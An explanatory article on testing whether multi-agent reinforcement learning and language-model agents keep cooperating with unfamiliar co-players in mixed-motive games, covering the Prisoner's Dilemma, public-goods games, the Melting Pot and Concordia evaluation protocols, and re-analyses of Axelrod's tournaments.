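# Testing whether cooperative AI agents still cooperate with strangers in mixed-motive games

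## Why a good training score says little about play with strangers

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by acting in the same environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Developers usually train these agents as a group and judge them by the group's scores. To test cooperation with strangers, a tester then puts the trained agents into a game with players they have never met, allows them no further training, and records how both sides do.

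The games that matter here are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Chess leaves its players nothing to cooperate about, and a game that pays every player the same amount gives nobody a reason to cheat. Most real dealings lie somewhere in between. So do most of the test situations in *Melting Pot 2.0*, by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), a suite of games and co-players for trying out agents that learn in groups. (A co-player is any other agent in the same game, whether partner or rival.)

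Strangers are a problem because agents built by different parties meet after training, in proportions nobody knows in advance. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or they may sell so well that they soon outnumber everything else. Their share can also change suddenly if a competitor recalls its vehicles or a government bans human driving. The cars should do well at any of these shares and cope with road users they never met in training. If the company trains its cars only among themselves, it has some evidence about how they do on a road where every car behaves like its own, but very little about any other road. Agents built on language models face the same difficulty, and *Evaluating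 Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) evaluates them with tests of the same design.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game that shows the problem. Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it earns more points whatever the co-player does. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) call such a move a dominant action in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If both players choose it, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

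A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, give a stricter definition that also fits games with no moves labelled C and D. They call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that sum is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. A game is a social dilemma if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium, meaning a pair in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. So if one player commits to always cooperating, the other can gain at its expense.

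A player can respond to a defection only if the game is repeated. In a ten-round version, the same two players meet every round and remember all the earlier moves. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has seen so far. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) formally defines a policy for this game as a function that takes the history of past rounds and returns the probability of cooperating in the next.

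An agent's return is the total reward it collects, here its points over the ten rounds. In longer games, designers often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor of 1 or less, so that distant rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is a family of trial-and-error methods for finding policies with a high expected return. The agent plays and receives rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to larger returns more likely.

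### Four policies and their scores

A few simple policies cover the cases a tester has to worry about. Always-cooperate plays C in every round, and always-defect plays D. Tit-for-tat, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, plays C first and then copies its co-player's previous move.

The remaining policy is a "handshake" agent. It plays D in round one and C in round two, then checks whether its co-player did the same. If so, it plays tit-for-tat from then on. If not, it defects for the rest of the game. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) compares this opening to a password, which an outsider may also guess by chance. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) reports a policy with the same rule that emerged from simulated evolution, without anyone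 writing it by hand.

Each of the four can play ten rounds against a copy of itself:

| Policy | Moves of each copy, rounds 1 to 10 | Return of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C C C C C | 30 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D D D D D | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C C C C C C C | 30 |
| Handshake | D C C C C C C C C C | 28 |

Each agent in the handshake pair earns 1 point in the first round, when both defect, and 3 points in each of the next nine. The first-round defection loses each agent 2 points but lets the two recognize each other. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* points out that any handshake other than plain cooperation must include a defection, because an opening of only Cs would not distinguish a partner from a stranger who also cooperates.

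On these scores, always defect is the only agent that looks bad. The other three look like good cooperators, though a stranger who defects can exploit always cooperate in every round, and the handshake agent defects in every round after the opening against a stranger who opens with C. A careful tester might notice the handshake agent's missing 2 points in a ten-round game with a known maximum. But in a larger game, where returns vary between episodes and the best possible score is uncertain, a gap of that size would be easy to mistake for noise.

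None of the four counts rounds, even though the game has a known end. A player that does count can score more against tit-for-tat than a steady cooperator can. It cooperates nine times and defects in the tenth round, when tit-for-tat can no longer reply, and earns 32 points instead of 30. This is the best response to tit-for-tat over ten rounds, meaning the policy that earns the most against that fixed co-player. Albrecht and colleagues call this kind of behavior an end-game effect. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games that stopped at random, so there was no known last round to exploit.

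### What training leaves untried

Tit-for-tat and always cooperate make the same moves when each plays a copy of itself. They respond differently to defection, but in these matches neither player ever defects. Most of a policy goes unused in this way, even in so small a game. Each round can end in four ways, so there are 4^(n−1) possible histories before round n, which adds up to 349,525 over ten rounds. A policy must specify a move for every one of them, but a match between two policies that never randomise reaches only ten. If a stranger makes one unexpected move, the game reaches a history outside those ten, and the training score gives no information about what the agent does there.

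In real training, an agent does meet some defections, because its partners' learning algorithms try random moves. But these are mostly isolated moves by a partner that otherwise behaves much like the agent, and they tend to become rarer as the policies settle. They prepare the agent poorly for a stranger who defects consistently and on purpose.

Such agents are usually trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies or recent versions of itself, or against agents learning alongside it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that self-play has surpassed human experts in Go, chess, poker and video games. These are games of conflict, and the success may not carry over to mixed-motive games. In a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium policy guarantees an agent a minimum expected result against any opponent,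 including a stranger. Mixed-motive games offer no such guarantee. The repeated game can have several equilibria, some cooperative and some not, and doing well in one of them with a familiar partner doesn't show how an agent will do with a partner that learned to play another.

### Shared policy and shared reward

Two features of self-play are easy to confuse, because both make a group of agents look like a team.

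A shared policy is one policy, usually one neural network, that plays several or all seats in the game. This is called parameter sharing, and *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it to work by Tan in 1993. It is attractive because, as Albrecht and colleagues explain, the network stays the same size however many agents there are, and experience from every seat helps to train it. They also distinguish "policy self-play", in which a policy trains directly against itself, from "algorithm self-play", in which the agents need only use the same learning algorithm and may each end up with their own policy.

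Under a shared reward, each agent receives the group's total or average return instead of its own points. Researchers call agents trained this way prosocial. Sharing rewards is a common way to resolve mixed-motive dilemmas in training, according to *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020).

Agents can share a policy without sharing rewards, and they can share rewards without sharing a policy. A chess program that plays both sides uses one policy for two players with exactly opposed rewards. Leibo and colleagues trained a separate agent for every seat, and in the prosocial versions of their experiments they gave every agent the group's average reward.

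In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best action in self-play depends on whether each seat earns its own points or both receive the average. If each seat earns its own points, defection still earns more, bringing 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, even though the same network plays both seats. If both seats receive the average, cooperating brings 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperation is then the dominant action, so training no longer poses a dilemma. The agent also has no incentive to learn retaliation, because punishing a defector lowers the average. If it then meets a stranger who defects, and each side keeps its own points, it will keep cooperating and earn 0 a round while the stranger earns 5.

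Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents through self-play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding each agent only for its own points. Each agent could see the last round's moves, and play began as if both had just cooperated, so the agents could have learned tit-for-tat. Instead, they tended to learn to always defect. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the experimenters cut the reward for defecting on a cooperator so far that cooperating was the better move anyway.

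Lerer and Peysakhovich then used a richer game, Coins, in which two players move around a 5-by-5 board where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Agents trained in self-play on their individual rewards learned to grab every coin, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to leave each other's coins alone.

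The experimenters combined these two policies into a strategy called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). It follows the cooperative policy until the partner's gains from cheating pass a threshold, switches to the selfish policy for long enough to make the cheating unprofitable, and then returns to cooperation.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, the purely cooperative agents scored highest with copies of themselves but did much worse than amTFT against a selfish agent. In self-play, the pure cooperators averaged 68 points, amTFT 63 and the selfish agents 2. When paired with a selfish agent, the pure cooperator scored −56 and its partner 109, whereas amTFT lost only 14. The five points by which amTFT trailed in self-play were a small loss compared with that protection.

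### Three diagnoses

A useful test therefore has to separate three kinds of agent whose training scores may be nearly the same.

Naive cooperation means cooperating whatever the co-player does. The strategy "always cooperate" is the pure case, and training agents on a shared reward is an obvious way to produce it. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* describes a learned version in which some agents in a group give up their individual task to do the prosocial work, and keep doing it however radically the group's make-up changes. A fleet of self-driving cars with this trait would yield to everyone, and aggressive drivers would soon learn that.

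Brittle reciprocity means rewarding and punishing in a way that works only with partners trained the same way. The handshake agent relies on an explicit password, but a learned agent doesn't need one. Any habit that happened to spread through its training group, such as a particular way of signalling a merge, can do the same job, and a stranger who lacks the habit will look like a defector. Agapiou and colleagues warn of agents that become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior" while their developers believe they are making progress. This harms cooperative strangers as well as the agent's owner, since both lose the gains from cooperating.

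Conditional cooperation means cooperating with those who cooperate, withholding cooperation from those who do not, and resuming when they start cooperating again. Tit-for-tat does all three. Grim defect, a strategy listed in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, never resumes. It cooperates until the co-player's first defection and then defects for good. It too scores 30 against its copy, and it protects itself well against a defector, but a single slip by a well-meaning stranger ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Whether training can produce a more forgiving policy seems to depend a good deal on the training partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents that trained against a mixed pool of co-players settled on cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

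## Choosing the game and the mix of familiar and unfamiliar players

Naive, brittle and conditional cooperators can look the same until they meet a player who behaves differently from their training partners. The tester has to add such a player and should keep everything else as it was in training, because otherwise a drop in score could have other causes. Leibo and colleagues designed the Melting Pot protocol around this idea, and the organisers of the Concordia contest for language-model agents later adopted its main parts.

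### The protocol step by step

The protocol separates a game's world from its players. The substrate is the world and its rules: the map, the objects on it, how they move and what earns a reward. The trained agents under test are the focal population. The background population consists of unfamiliar co-players that the tester holds back for the test. A scenario combines a substrate, a background population and a fixed mix of seats for the two populations.

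Before the test, the developer may train the agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, provided nobody trains on the test scenarios (Agapiou and colleagues). The learning algorithm may use the co-players' rewards and observations during training. But in the test each agent has only its own view, so a policy that depends on the extra information will do badly.

The tester then fills some seats with focal agents and the rest with background players, runs the game and records the rewards. The agents get no further training, which makes the test zero-shot. They can still react to what they see, because a policy takes in everything that has happened so far in the episode, but they can't practise against the same strangers over many episodes.

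*Melting Pot*, a short announcement of the suite (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), gives two reasons why a system that worked in development may fail in use. The physical environment may change (for a car, the weather or the light), or the other individuals may behave differently. Keeping the substrate fixed isolates the second reason.

To define the score, suppose that a substrate M has N seats. The tester marks each seat i with a number c_i, which is 1 if a focal agent sits there and 0 if a background player does, and m is the number of focal seats. The two populations are probability distributions over policies, f for the focal one and g for the background one. The score is the focal per-capita return:

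R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) × Σ_i c_i × E[R_i(π | M)]

π is the list of policies in play, one for each seat. The tester draws the policy for seat i from f if c_i is 1, and from g if c_i is 0. R_i(π | M) is seat i's expected total reward when those policies play the game, and E averages over the draws. The sum runs over all N seats, but multiplying by c_i drops the background players. Dividing by m then gives the average per focal agent. A background player therefore affects the score only by changing the focal agents' rewards.

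### Resident, visitor and universalization mode

A scenario is in resident mode if the focal players outnumber the background players. It tests whether the cooperation the focal players learned in training continues when a few strangers join them. In visitor mode the background players are the majority, and the scenario usually tests whether a newcomer can work out the habits of the players around it and fit in. A maker of self-driving cars would need both tests, because its cars could be the majority on some roads and the minority on others.

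The mode, resident or visitor, is a separate choice from the kind of stranger. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* explains the combinations in terms from evolutionary game theory. Residents who meet an uncooperative stranger have to resist an invasion. If the stranger is cooperative, the test is whether the residents' cooperation stays stable. A visitor among cooperators has to adapt to a pattern of cooperation that may differ from its own.

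Universalization mode has no background players. The tester draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every seat. Leibo and colleagues compare this to asking, "how would you like it if everyone behaved like you?" They don't regard it as a real test of generalization because it involves no strangers, so a developer could easily make it part of training. They kept it because it helps to explain failures. Agapiou and colleagues define only resident and visitor mode in the protocol for the second version of the suite.

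### A worked example with five players

A public-goods game shows how much the mode matters. Five players each decide whether to contribute. For each contribution, the contributor loses 1 point and all five players, including the contributor, gain 0.6 points each. If k players contribute, each contributor earns 0.6k − 1 points and each free rider earns 0.6k.

Each point a player contributes returns 3 points to the group in total but only 0.6 to the contributor, so the group gains while the contributor loses 0.4, whatever the others do. Behavioural economists have long used games of this form in the laboratory. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a version in which each token returns 0.4 to each of four players, and notes that people tend to contribute about half of what they have at first, then drift slowly towards free riding.

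If the focal agents always contribute, then in resident mode, with four of them and one free rider, k is 4. The focal per-capita return is 1.4, and the free rider earns 2.4. In visitor mode, a single focal agent among four free riders earns −0.4. When the policy is universalized, all five players contribute and each earns 2.

A focal agent that never contributes earns 2.4 as the only visitor among four contributors, where a contributing visitor would earn 2. When every player is a copy of it, it earns nothing.

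Players cannot respond to each other in a single round, so the next step is to repeat the game. The table adds two reciprocators, which both contribute in the first round. After that, the strict one contributes only if all four other players contributed in the previous round, and the tolerant one contributes if at least three did. The figures are each focal player's total over ten rounds, and the background players never change their behaviour.

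| Focal policy | Resident, with one free rider | Sole visitor among four free riders | Sole visitor among four contributors | Universalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 14 | −4 | 20 | 20 |
| Never contribute | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Strict reciprocator | 1.4 | −0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| Tolerant reciprocator | 14 | −0.4 | 20 | 20 |

Universalization identifies only the free rider. Visiting four free riders distinguishes the naive contributor, who loses 4 points, from the two reciprocators, who lose 0.4 before they stop contributing. Only resident mode distinguishes the reciprocators from each other. When four strict reciprocators host one free rider, they all stop contributing in the second round, which hurts them far more than it hurts the free rider. Tolerant reciprocators keep contributing despite one free rider and retain most of the gains.

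The average of the four columns is 13.4 for the tolerant reciprocator, 12.5 for the naive contributor, 10.25 for the strict reciprocator and 6 for the free rider. Leaving out the resident scenario would give both reciprocators 13.2 and the naive contributor 12, which moves the strict reciprocator above the naive contributor. The ranking of two policies can therefore depend on which scenarios the tester picks, even in a game this small.

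### Fixed division of labour, and roles

The formula draws each focal seat's policy independently, which puts a group with a fixed division of labour at a disadvantage.

Five agents might train together in a game where some players must clean a river so that apples grow for everyone. Two of them learn to clean and three learn to pick apples, and the team does very well. In a test with five focal seats, the tester draws five times from this group with replacement. The chance of getting exactly two cleaners is about 35 percent, and the chance of getting none is about 8 percent. In universalization mode, the mix of two cleaners and three pickers can never occur, because all five players are cleaners (two times in five) or all are pickers.

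Leibo and colleagues intended this because, they argue, a training algorithm can't control which agents will end up together and so shouldn't rely on a particular line-up. Agents can still divide up the work, but they have to do it during the episode, by watching the others and taking on whatever is missing. In one of the suite's chemistry games, a population that did well in training and in the other scenarios had low universalization scores because some of its agents had become specialists.

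Whether the penalty is fair depends on how the agents will be used. A firm that always deploys the same five robots together would lose points for an arrangement that works well for it. For agents that meet in unpredictable combinations, the penalty reflects a real weakness.

In games whose rules assign players different jobs, drawing each player independently makes no sense, because a policy that learned to play the prey can't be expected to play the predator. Agapiou and colleagues therefore added roles in Melting Pot 2.0. A role determines what a player can observe and which actions it has. The developer gets a "substrate factory", a function that takes a list of roles and returns a game for those players, and can use it to train agents for every role. The focal population becomes a distribution over policies for each role, and the tester fills a predator's seat only with agents that can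 play predators.

Roles can also set players' preferences. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries, and berries of a colour ripen faster the more of that colour there are. By default, eight players prefer red and eight prefer green, and a berry of the preferred colour is worth 2 instead of 1. In one scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who all plant green. The focal players do best by going along with the majority. They have experience of preferring red from training, but they don't know in advance which combination of preferences and strangers they will face in the test.

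Drawing players by role removes the penalty only for a division of labour set by the game's rules. If agents with the same role have worked out among themselves who cleans and who eats, they are as exposed to the penalty as before.

### What makes a game suitable

A game has to offer gains from cooperation that the agents can reach. None of the agents that Leibo and colleagues trained on their cooking games learned to play better than random, so a low score in those games is not evidence about how the agents treat strangers.

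The game must also give players an incentive to defect. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast versions of several Melting Pot games, uses a formal test for this from earlier work. Full cooperation must pay each player more than full defection, and more than cooperating alone. Defecting must also pay better than cooperating when few others cooperate (called fear), when many do (greed), or both. The public-goods game passes this test. Full cooperation pays each player 2, full defection pays 0, and a lone contributor gets −0.4. Defecting pays 0.4 more than contributing however many others contribute, so the game has both fear and greed.

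A Schelling diagram shows such a test visually by plotting separate lines for the returns from cooperating and defecting against the number of co-players who cooperate. For the public-goods game, the lines are parallel and 0.4 apart. Guo and colleagues use such diagrams to check that the games in their suite are social dilemmas.

The diagram is harder to draw for a game in which players walk around a map, because no single action counts as cooperating. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) altered its games to produce cooperators and defectors. In a harvesting game, it stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In the river game, it removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning.

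*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) sets a stricter condition, that the group's total reward must rise with every additional cooperator. Commons Harvest and Clean Up meet it, but a third game fails because the group does best when one player defects. Such a game is awkward for testing cooperation, since an agent that takes advantage of the others may be raising the group's total.

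The last requirement is that an agent can notice a defection, remember it and still have time to respond, since otherwise it can't withhold cooperation from the defector. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, point out that the response has to come within the same episode. If an agent copies a co-player's habits only over many episodes of training, the co-player faces no consequences within an episode for what it does there.

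### Four grid-world games

Coins, the two-player game in which taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other player 2 points, is the easiest of these games for noticing defection. In the version that Eccles and colleagues used, both players see the whole 5-by-5 board, and the victim feels the loss at once. Their reciprocating agents learned with the help of a running tally. Each harmful pick-up counted −1, and older ones counted for less:

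N = Σ_i λ^(t−i) × n_i

Here t is the present step, n_i is −1 if the player took a harmful coin at step i and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly past harms fade from the tally. They fade more slowly when λ is larger. Any agent that reciprocates needs a memory of this kind, whether a designer wrote it in or training produced it.

The "in the matrix" games turn small payoff tables such as the Prisoner's Dilemma into games on a map. Players walk around picking up resources, each of which stands for one of the moves, say cooperate or defect. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, the game compares what the two are carrying. If a player holds ρ_i items of resource i, the weight of move i in its strategy is

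v_i = ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j

and its reward is v^T A w, where v and w are the player's own weights and its partner's, and A is the payoff table. In Melting Pot 2.0, the Prisoner's Dilemma table is the one from the previous section, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and every inventory starts with one item of each kind. Suppose that Ann picks up four cooperate items and Ben picks up two defect items. Ann then holds five of six items for cooperation, and Ben holds one of four. Ann earns about 0.96 and Ben about 3.88.

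Cooperation is thus a matter of degree. Because players start with some items, nobody can cooperate or defect completely, though a player can get close by collecting more before interacting. Players can't see each other's inventories, but they can estimate a partner's by remembering what it picked up, or by working backwards from the reward and their memory of their own items. After an interaction, both players leave the map briefly and their inventories reset. In the two-player version, trained agents usually have more than 50 interactions per episode, which gives them plenty of time to respond. Its episodes run for at least 1,000 steps and then end at random, which guards against end-game effects.

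Clean Up is a public-goods game for seven players. Each apple is worth 1 point, but apples grow in the orchard only while pollution in a nearby river stays below a certain level, and the river fills with pollution at a constant rate. Cleaning the river earns no points, and a player has to leave the orchard to do it. Players can also zap each other with a beam that removes the target for 50 steps, which they can use to punish free riders or to get rid of rivals.

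People face the same conflict in Clean Up. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes an experiment in which human players who contributed more than their group's average collected fewer apples than their peers, a strong relationship (β = −0.97).

Defectors are much harder to notice in Clean Up than in Coins. A Melting Pot agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows ahead of it and only one behind. An agent among the apples can tell from their slow growth that too few players are cleaning, but it may not know who is free riding. Clean Up is therefore a good test of whether agents can handle this uncertainty. But failure is also harder to interpret, because the agent may be unwilling to respond to free riders or may never have seen them.

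In Commons Harvest, the public good exists from the start, and the problem is to avoid destroying it. The chance that an eaten apple grows back in any given step depends on how many apples remain within 2 squares. It is 0.025 with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none, so a patch never grows back once its last apple is eaten. The average waits at the three nonzero rates are 40, 200 and 1,000 steps, and a whole episode in the first Melting Pot lasts 1,000 steps.

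A player alone would leave the last apple until close to the end of the game, but when others are playing, each player has a reason to eat it before somebody else does.

The suite has three versions of the game, which test different things. In the open version, all players have to limit their harvesting. In the closed version, the apples are in rooms with a single entrance, which one player can defend by zapping intruders. An agent can score well by keeping everyone out and harvesting carefully, so a high return is weak evidence of cooperation with strangers. In the partnership version, each room needs two defenders, so trust matters again, at least between those two.

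### Changing the game as well as the players

Melting Pot changes only the players. The agents already know the map and the rules, so if the focal return falls, the tester can attribute the drop to the unfamiliar players. But the result holds only for that one familiar game. An agent may have learned to deal well with free riders at this particular river and not know how to deal with them anywhere else.

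The Concordia protocol is designed to test agents with both new settings and new co-players, as separate kinds of novelty. In one of its text-based games, workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning, and in another, merchants haggle over fruit. For the final evaluation, the organisers made new versions of the games by changing the story's time and place and the number of players. They also brought in new co-players. Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much better in the development phase than in the final one. This may well be overfitting, but because the settings and the co-players changed together, the drop alone doesn't show which of them the agents had overfitted to.

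*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and hides the rules from agents. Its version of Clean Up has waste in five hues and three shades, and agents must discover which tools clean which waste. An agent's last two tool pick-ups form an ordered pair. Seven of the 16 possible pairs have a cleaning effect, so there are 16!/9!, or 57,657,600, ways to assign the effects. Its version of Commons Harvest has apples of five colours, with hidden rules for how much an apple is worth and how fast it regrows at each stage of ripeness, giving about 60 million possible rule sets.

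The rules and the map stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The agents are language models that can't talk to each other but keep notes from one trial to the next. Most of the tests use five copies of one model, which is close to universalization mode. Other tests put five different models together.

When a game has hidden rules, an agent could score poorly because of how the other players behave or because it doesn't know how the tools work. Guo and colleagues therefore also track how many of the hidden rules each agent has found. They report that finding the rules often improved returns without reliably sustaining cooperation, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate. If the budget allows, a more direct check is to run all four combinations of old and new game with old and new players. Comparing the results shows how much each change lowers scores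 on its own and whether making both changes lowers them by more than the sum of the two effects.

### Making cooperation pay

A high focal return doesn't always come from cooperation. In the public-goods game, a player among four unconditional contributors earns most by contributing nothing. Similarly, in the seven Coins scenarios in Melting Pot 2.0, the focal player earns most by cooperating in the four where its partner reciprocates and by grabbing every coin in the other three. An agent that maximised its return in all seven would exploit naive partners as well as cooperate with reciprocators.

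The Concordia protocol requires a scenario to be "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that a focal agent does well if, and only if, it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. If this condition holds, an agent's own return can serve as its cooperation score, and nobody has to decide how to weigh one player's welfare against another's. To build such a scenario, the designers sort the possible strategies in a game into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, then choose background players whose behaviour makes the cooperative ones more successful. Defection may still be tempting in the short run, but it should typically leave the defector worse off by the end.

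The condition depends on the co-players at least as much as on the game. Take a sole visitor in the ten-round public-goods game:

- Among four strict reciprocators, a visitor who always contributes earns 20. One who never does earns 2.4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so cooperation pays.
- Among four tolerant reciprocators, a visitor who never contributes earns 24. Each of the four still sees three others contributing and carries on, so the scenario rewards free riding.
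- Among four free riders there are no mutual gains to be had, and the best return is 0.

The tolerant rule did best as a focal policy, but it makes a poor background population for this purpose. Even the strict reciprocators can be exploited in the last round, since a visitor who contributes for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 20.4.

Whether an action is cooperative can also depend on the other players. One Clean Up scenario places three focal players among four altruists who spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the group's total reward is highest if the focal players just eat the apples. A tester who counted cleaning as cooperation would give lower scores to agents that recognized this.

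But if every scenario met this condition and rewarded cooperation, an agent that always cooperates would do as well as one that cooperates selectively, and the test could not detect naive cooperation. The Concordia organisers seem to have seen this problem, because they deliberately broke their own rule in some of the final scenarios by including co-players who offered no opportunity to cooperate. A good return in those scenarios shows that an agent can protect itself, so averaging these scores with the rest combines measures of two different abilities.

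## Assembling the co-players the agents have never met

The free riders, reciprocators or altruists that fill a scenario's background seats come from five main sources: strategies written by hand, bots trained for a role, agents from separate training runs, opponents that learn to exploit the agents under test, and people. The choice of source limits which weaknesses the test can find.

### Hand-written strategies

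In a small game, a tester can write down the co-players' rules. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs that play it. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, had the highest average score. Axelrod published an analysis and ran a second tournament, with 63 programs and match lengths that the entrants didn't know in advance. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod concluded that a program does well by being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

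Later re-analyses show how much tit-for-tat's success depended on the other entrants. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-examined the score table of Axelrod's first tournament. The top eight programs were all nice, so they scored about 600 points in each match among themselves. Their order depended largely on their matches with two programs that were not nice, Graaskamp's and Downing's. Axelrod called programs with this kind of influence kingmakers. Tit-for-tat earned 597 points against each of them. No other nice program earned more than 433 against Graaskamp's, and only Tideman and Chieruzzi's earned more than 309 against Downing's.

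Recomputing the averages without those two opponents moves tit-for-tat from first place to eighth, behind every other nice program. Four of the eight show the pattern:

| Program | Score against Graaskamp | Score against Downing | Average, all 15 opponents | Average without those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 597 | 597 | 504 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 310 | 601 | 500 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 433 | 158 | 486 | 515 |
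| Stein and Rapoport | 319 | 200 | 478 | 511 |

Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format, splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sending each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these tournaments, against 30 percent for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 25 percent for Stein and Rapoport's. Nice programs finish within a few points of one another in a final, so these results are better evidence that the ranking changes easily than that either rival plays better than tit-for-tat.

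The second tournament holds up somewhat better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the entrants' original code and ran the tournament 25,000 times, since some programs make random choices and Axelrod had reported only one run. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. But the field was friendly, with players cooperating in 75 percent of moves on average. Entrants had read about the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated with it.

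Knight and colleagues then added programs from a library of 209 other strategies. When they added one to four, tit-for-tat still won more often than any other original entry. When they added all 209, the best original entry, Borufsen's, placed 16th out of 272. Most of the strategies above it had been tuned by optimisation algorithms on large numbers of matches. These tuned strategies cooperated with strong opponents and took advantage of weak ones.

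Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested strategies against many different sets of opponents. They drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random, entered them in four kinds of tournament (with and without random errors, and with fixed or random match lengths), and repeated this about 11,400 times. No strategy did well in all four kinds. The winners usually cooperated about as often as the average entrant in their tournament, so what counts as good play depends on the other entrants.

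A pool can also contain players that secretly work together. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes how a Southampton University team entered 60 programs in the 2004 anniversary tournament. The programs could recognise one another and colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places. The programs worked like the handshake agent, except that some sacrificed their own scores for the others.

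Hand-written co-players take little compute, and a tester knows exactly what each will do, so a bad result is easy to trace to its cause. But they cover only the behaviors somebody thought to write, and they are hard to write for games where players move around a map.

### Bots trained for a role

For games such as Clean Up, Leibo and colleagues trained the background players, which they call bots, by reinforcement learning. They built the bots in three steps.

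In the first step, specification, the designer decides what the bot should do and writes a reward that encourages it. The game software records events, such as a player eating an apple or zapping somebody, and the designer can reward the bot directly for the right ones. This makes the bot's task much easier than that of the focal agents, who have to learn from the screen image and the game's own rewards.

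Some behaviours can't be captured by a single reward. For these, the designers train simple behaviours separately and join them with a short if-then script. One of their Clean Up bots, for example, cleans the river only when other players are cleaning. *Melting Pot Contest* (2024), a report by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues on a 2023 competition that used the suite, describes how such a bot learns. During training, the network's goal changes at random intervals, and the network is rewarded for pursuing the current one. In the test, the script sets the goal and the network pursues it, which is why they call the method a puppet.

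A conditional cleaner of this kind can distinguish several types of focal agent. If all the background players are such bots, none of them will start cleaning unless the focal agent does. Once it cleans, they will help, but they may stop if it stops.

The second step is to train the bots. They will meet strangers in the test, so the designers train them alongside players likely to behave as focal agents do. In a game based on rock, paper, scissors, they trained specialists in each of the three moves together with "free" bots that received the game's ordinary rewards. The free bots typically don't appear in the final scenarios.

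In the last step, each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with a set of fixed bots, some of which it trained with and some of which are new to it. The designers reject any candidate that doesn't do what they rewarded it for.

These checks can't rule out that a bot behaves strangely when it meets a focal agent unlike any in its training. For example, a conditional cleaner might fail to recognise an unusual way of cleaning and leave a cooperative agent to do the work alone. The agent would then score low because of the bot's mistake. Testers can watch for this by recording the bots' behaviour during the test, such as how often the conditional cleaner cleans when others are cleaning.

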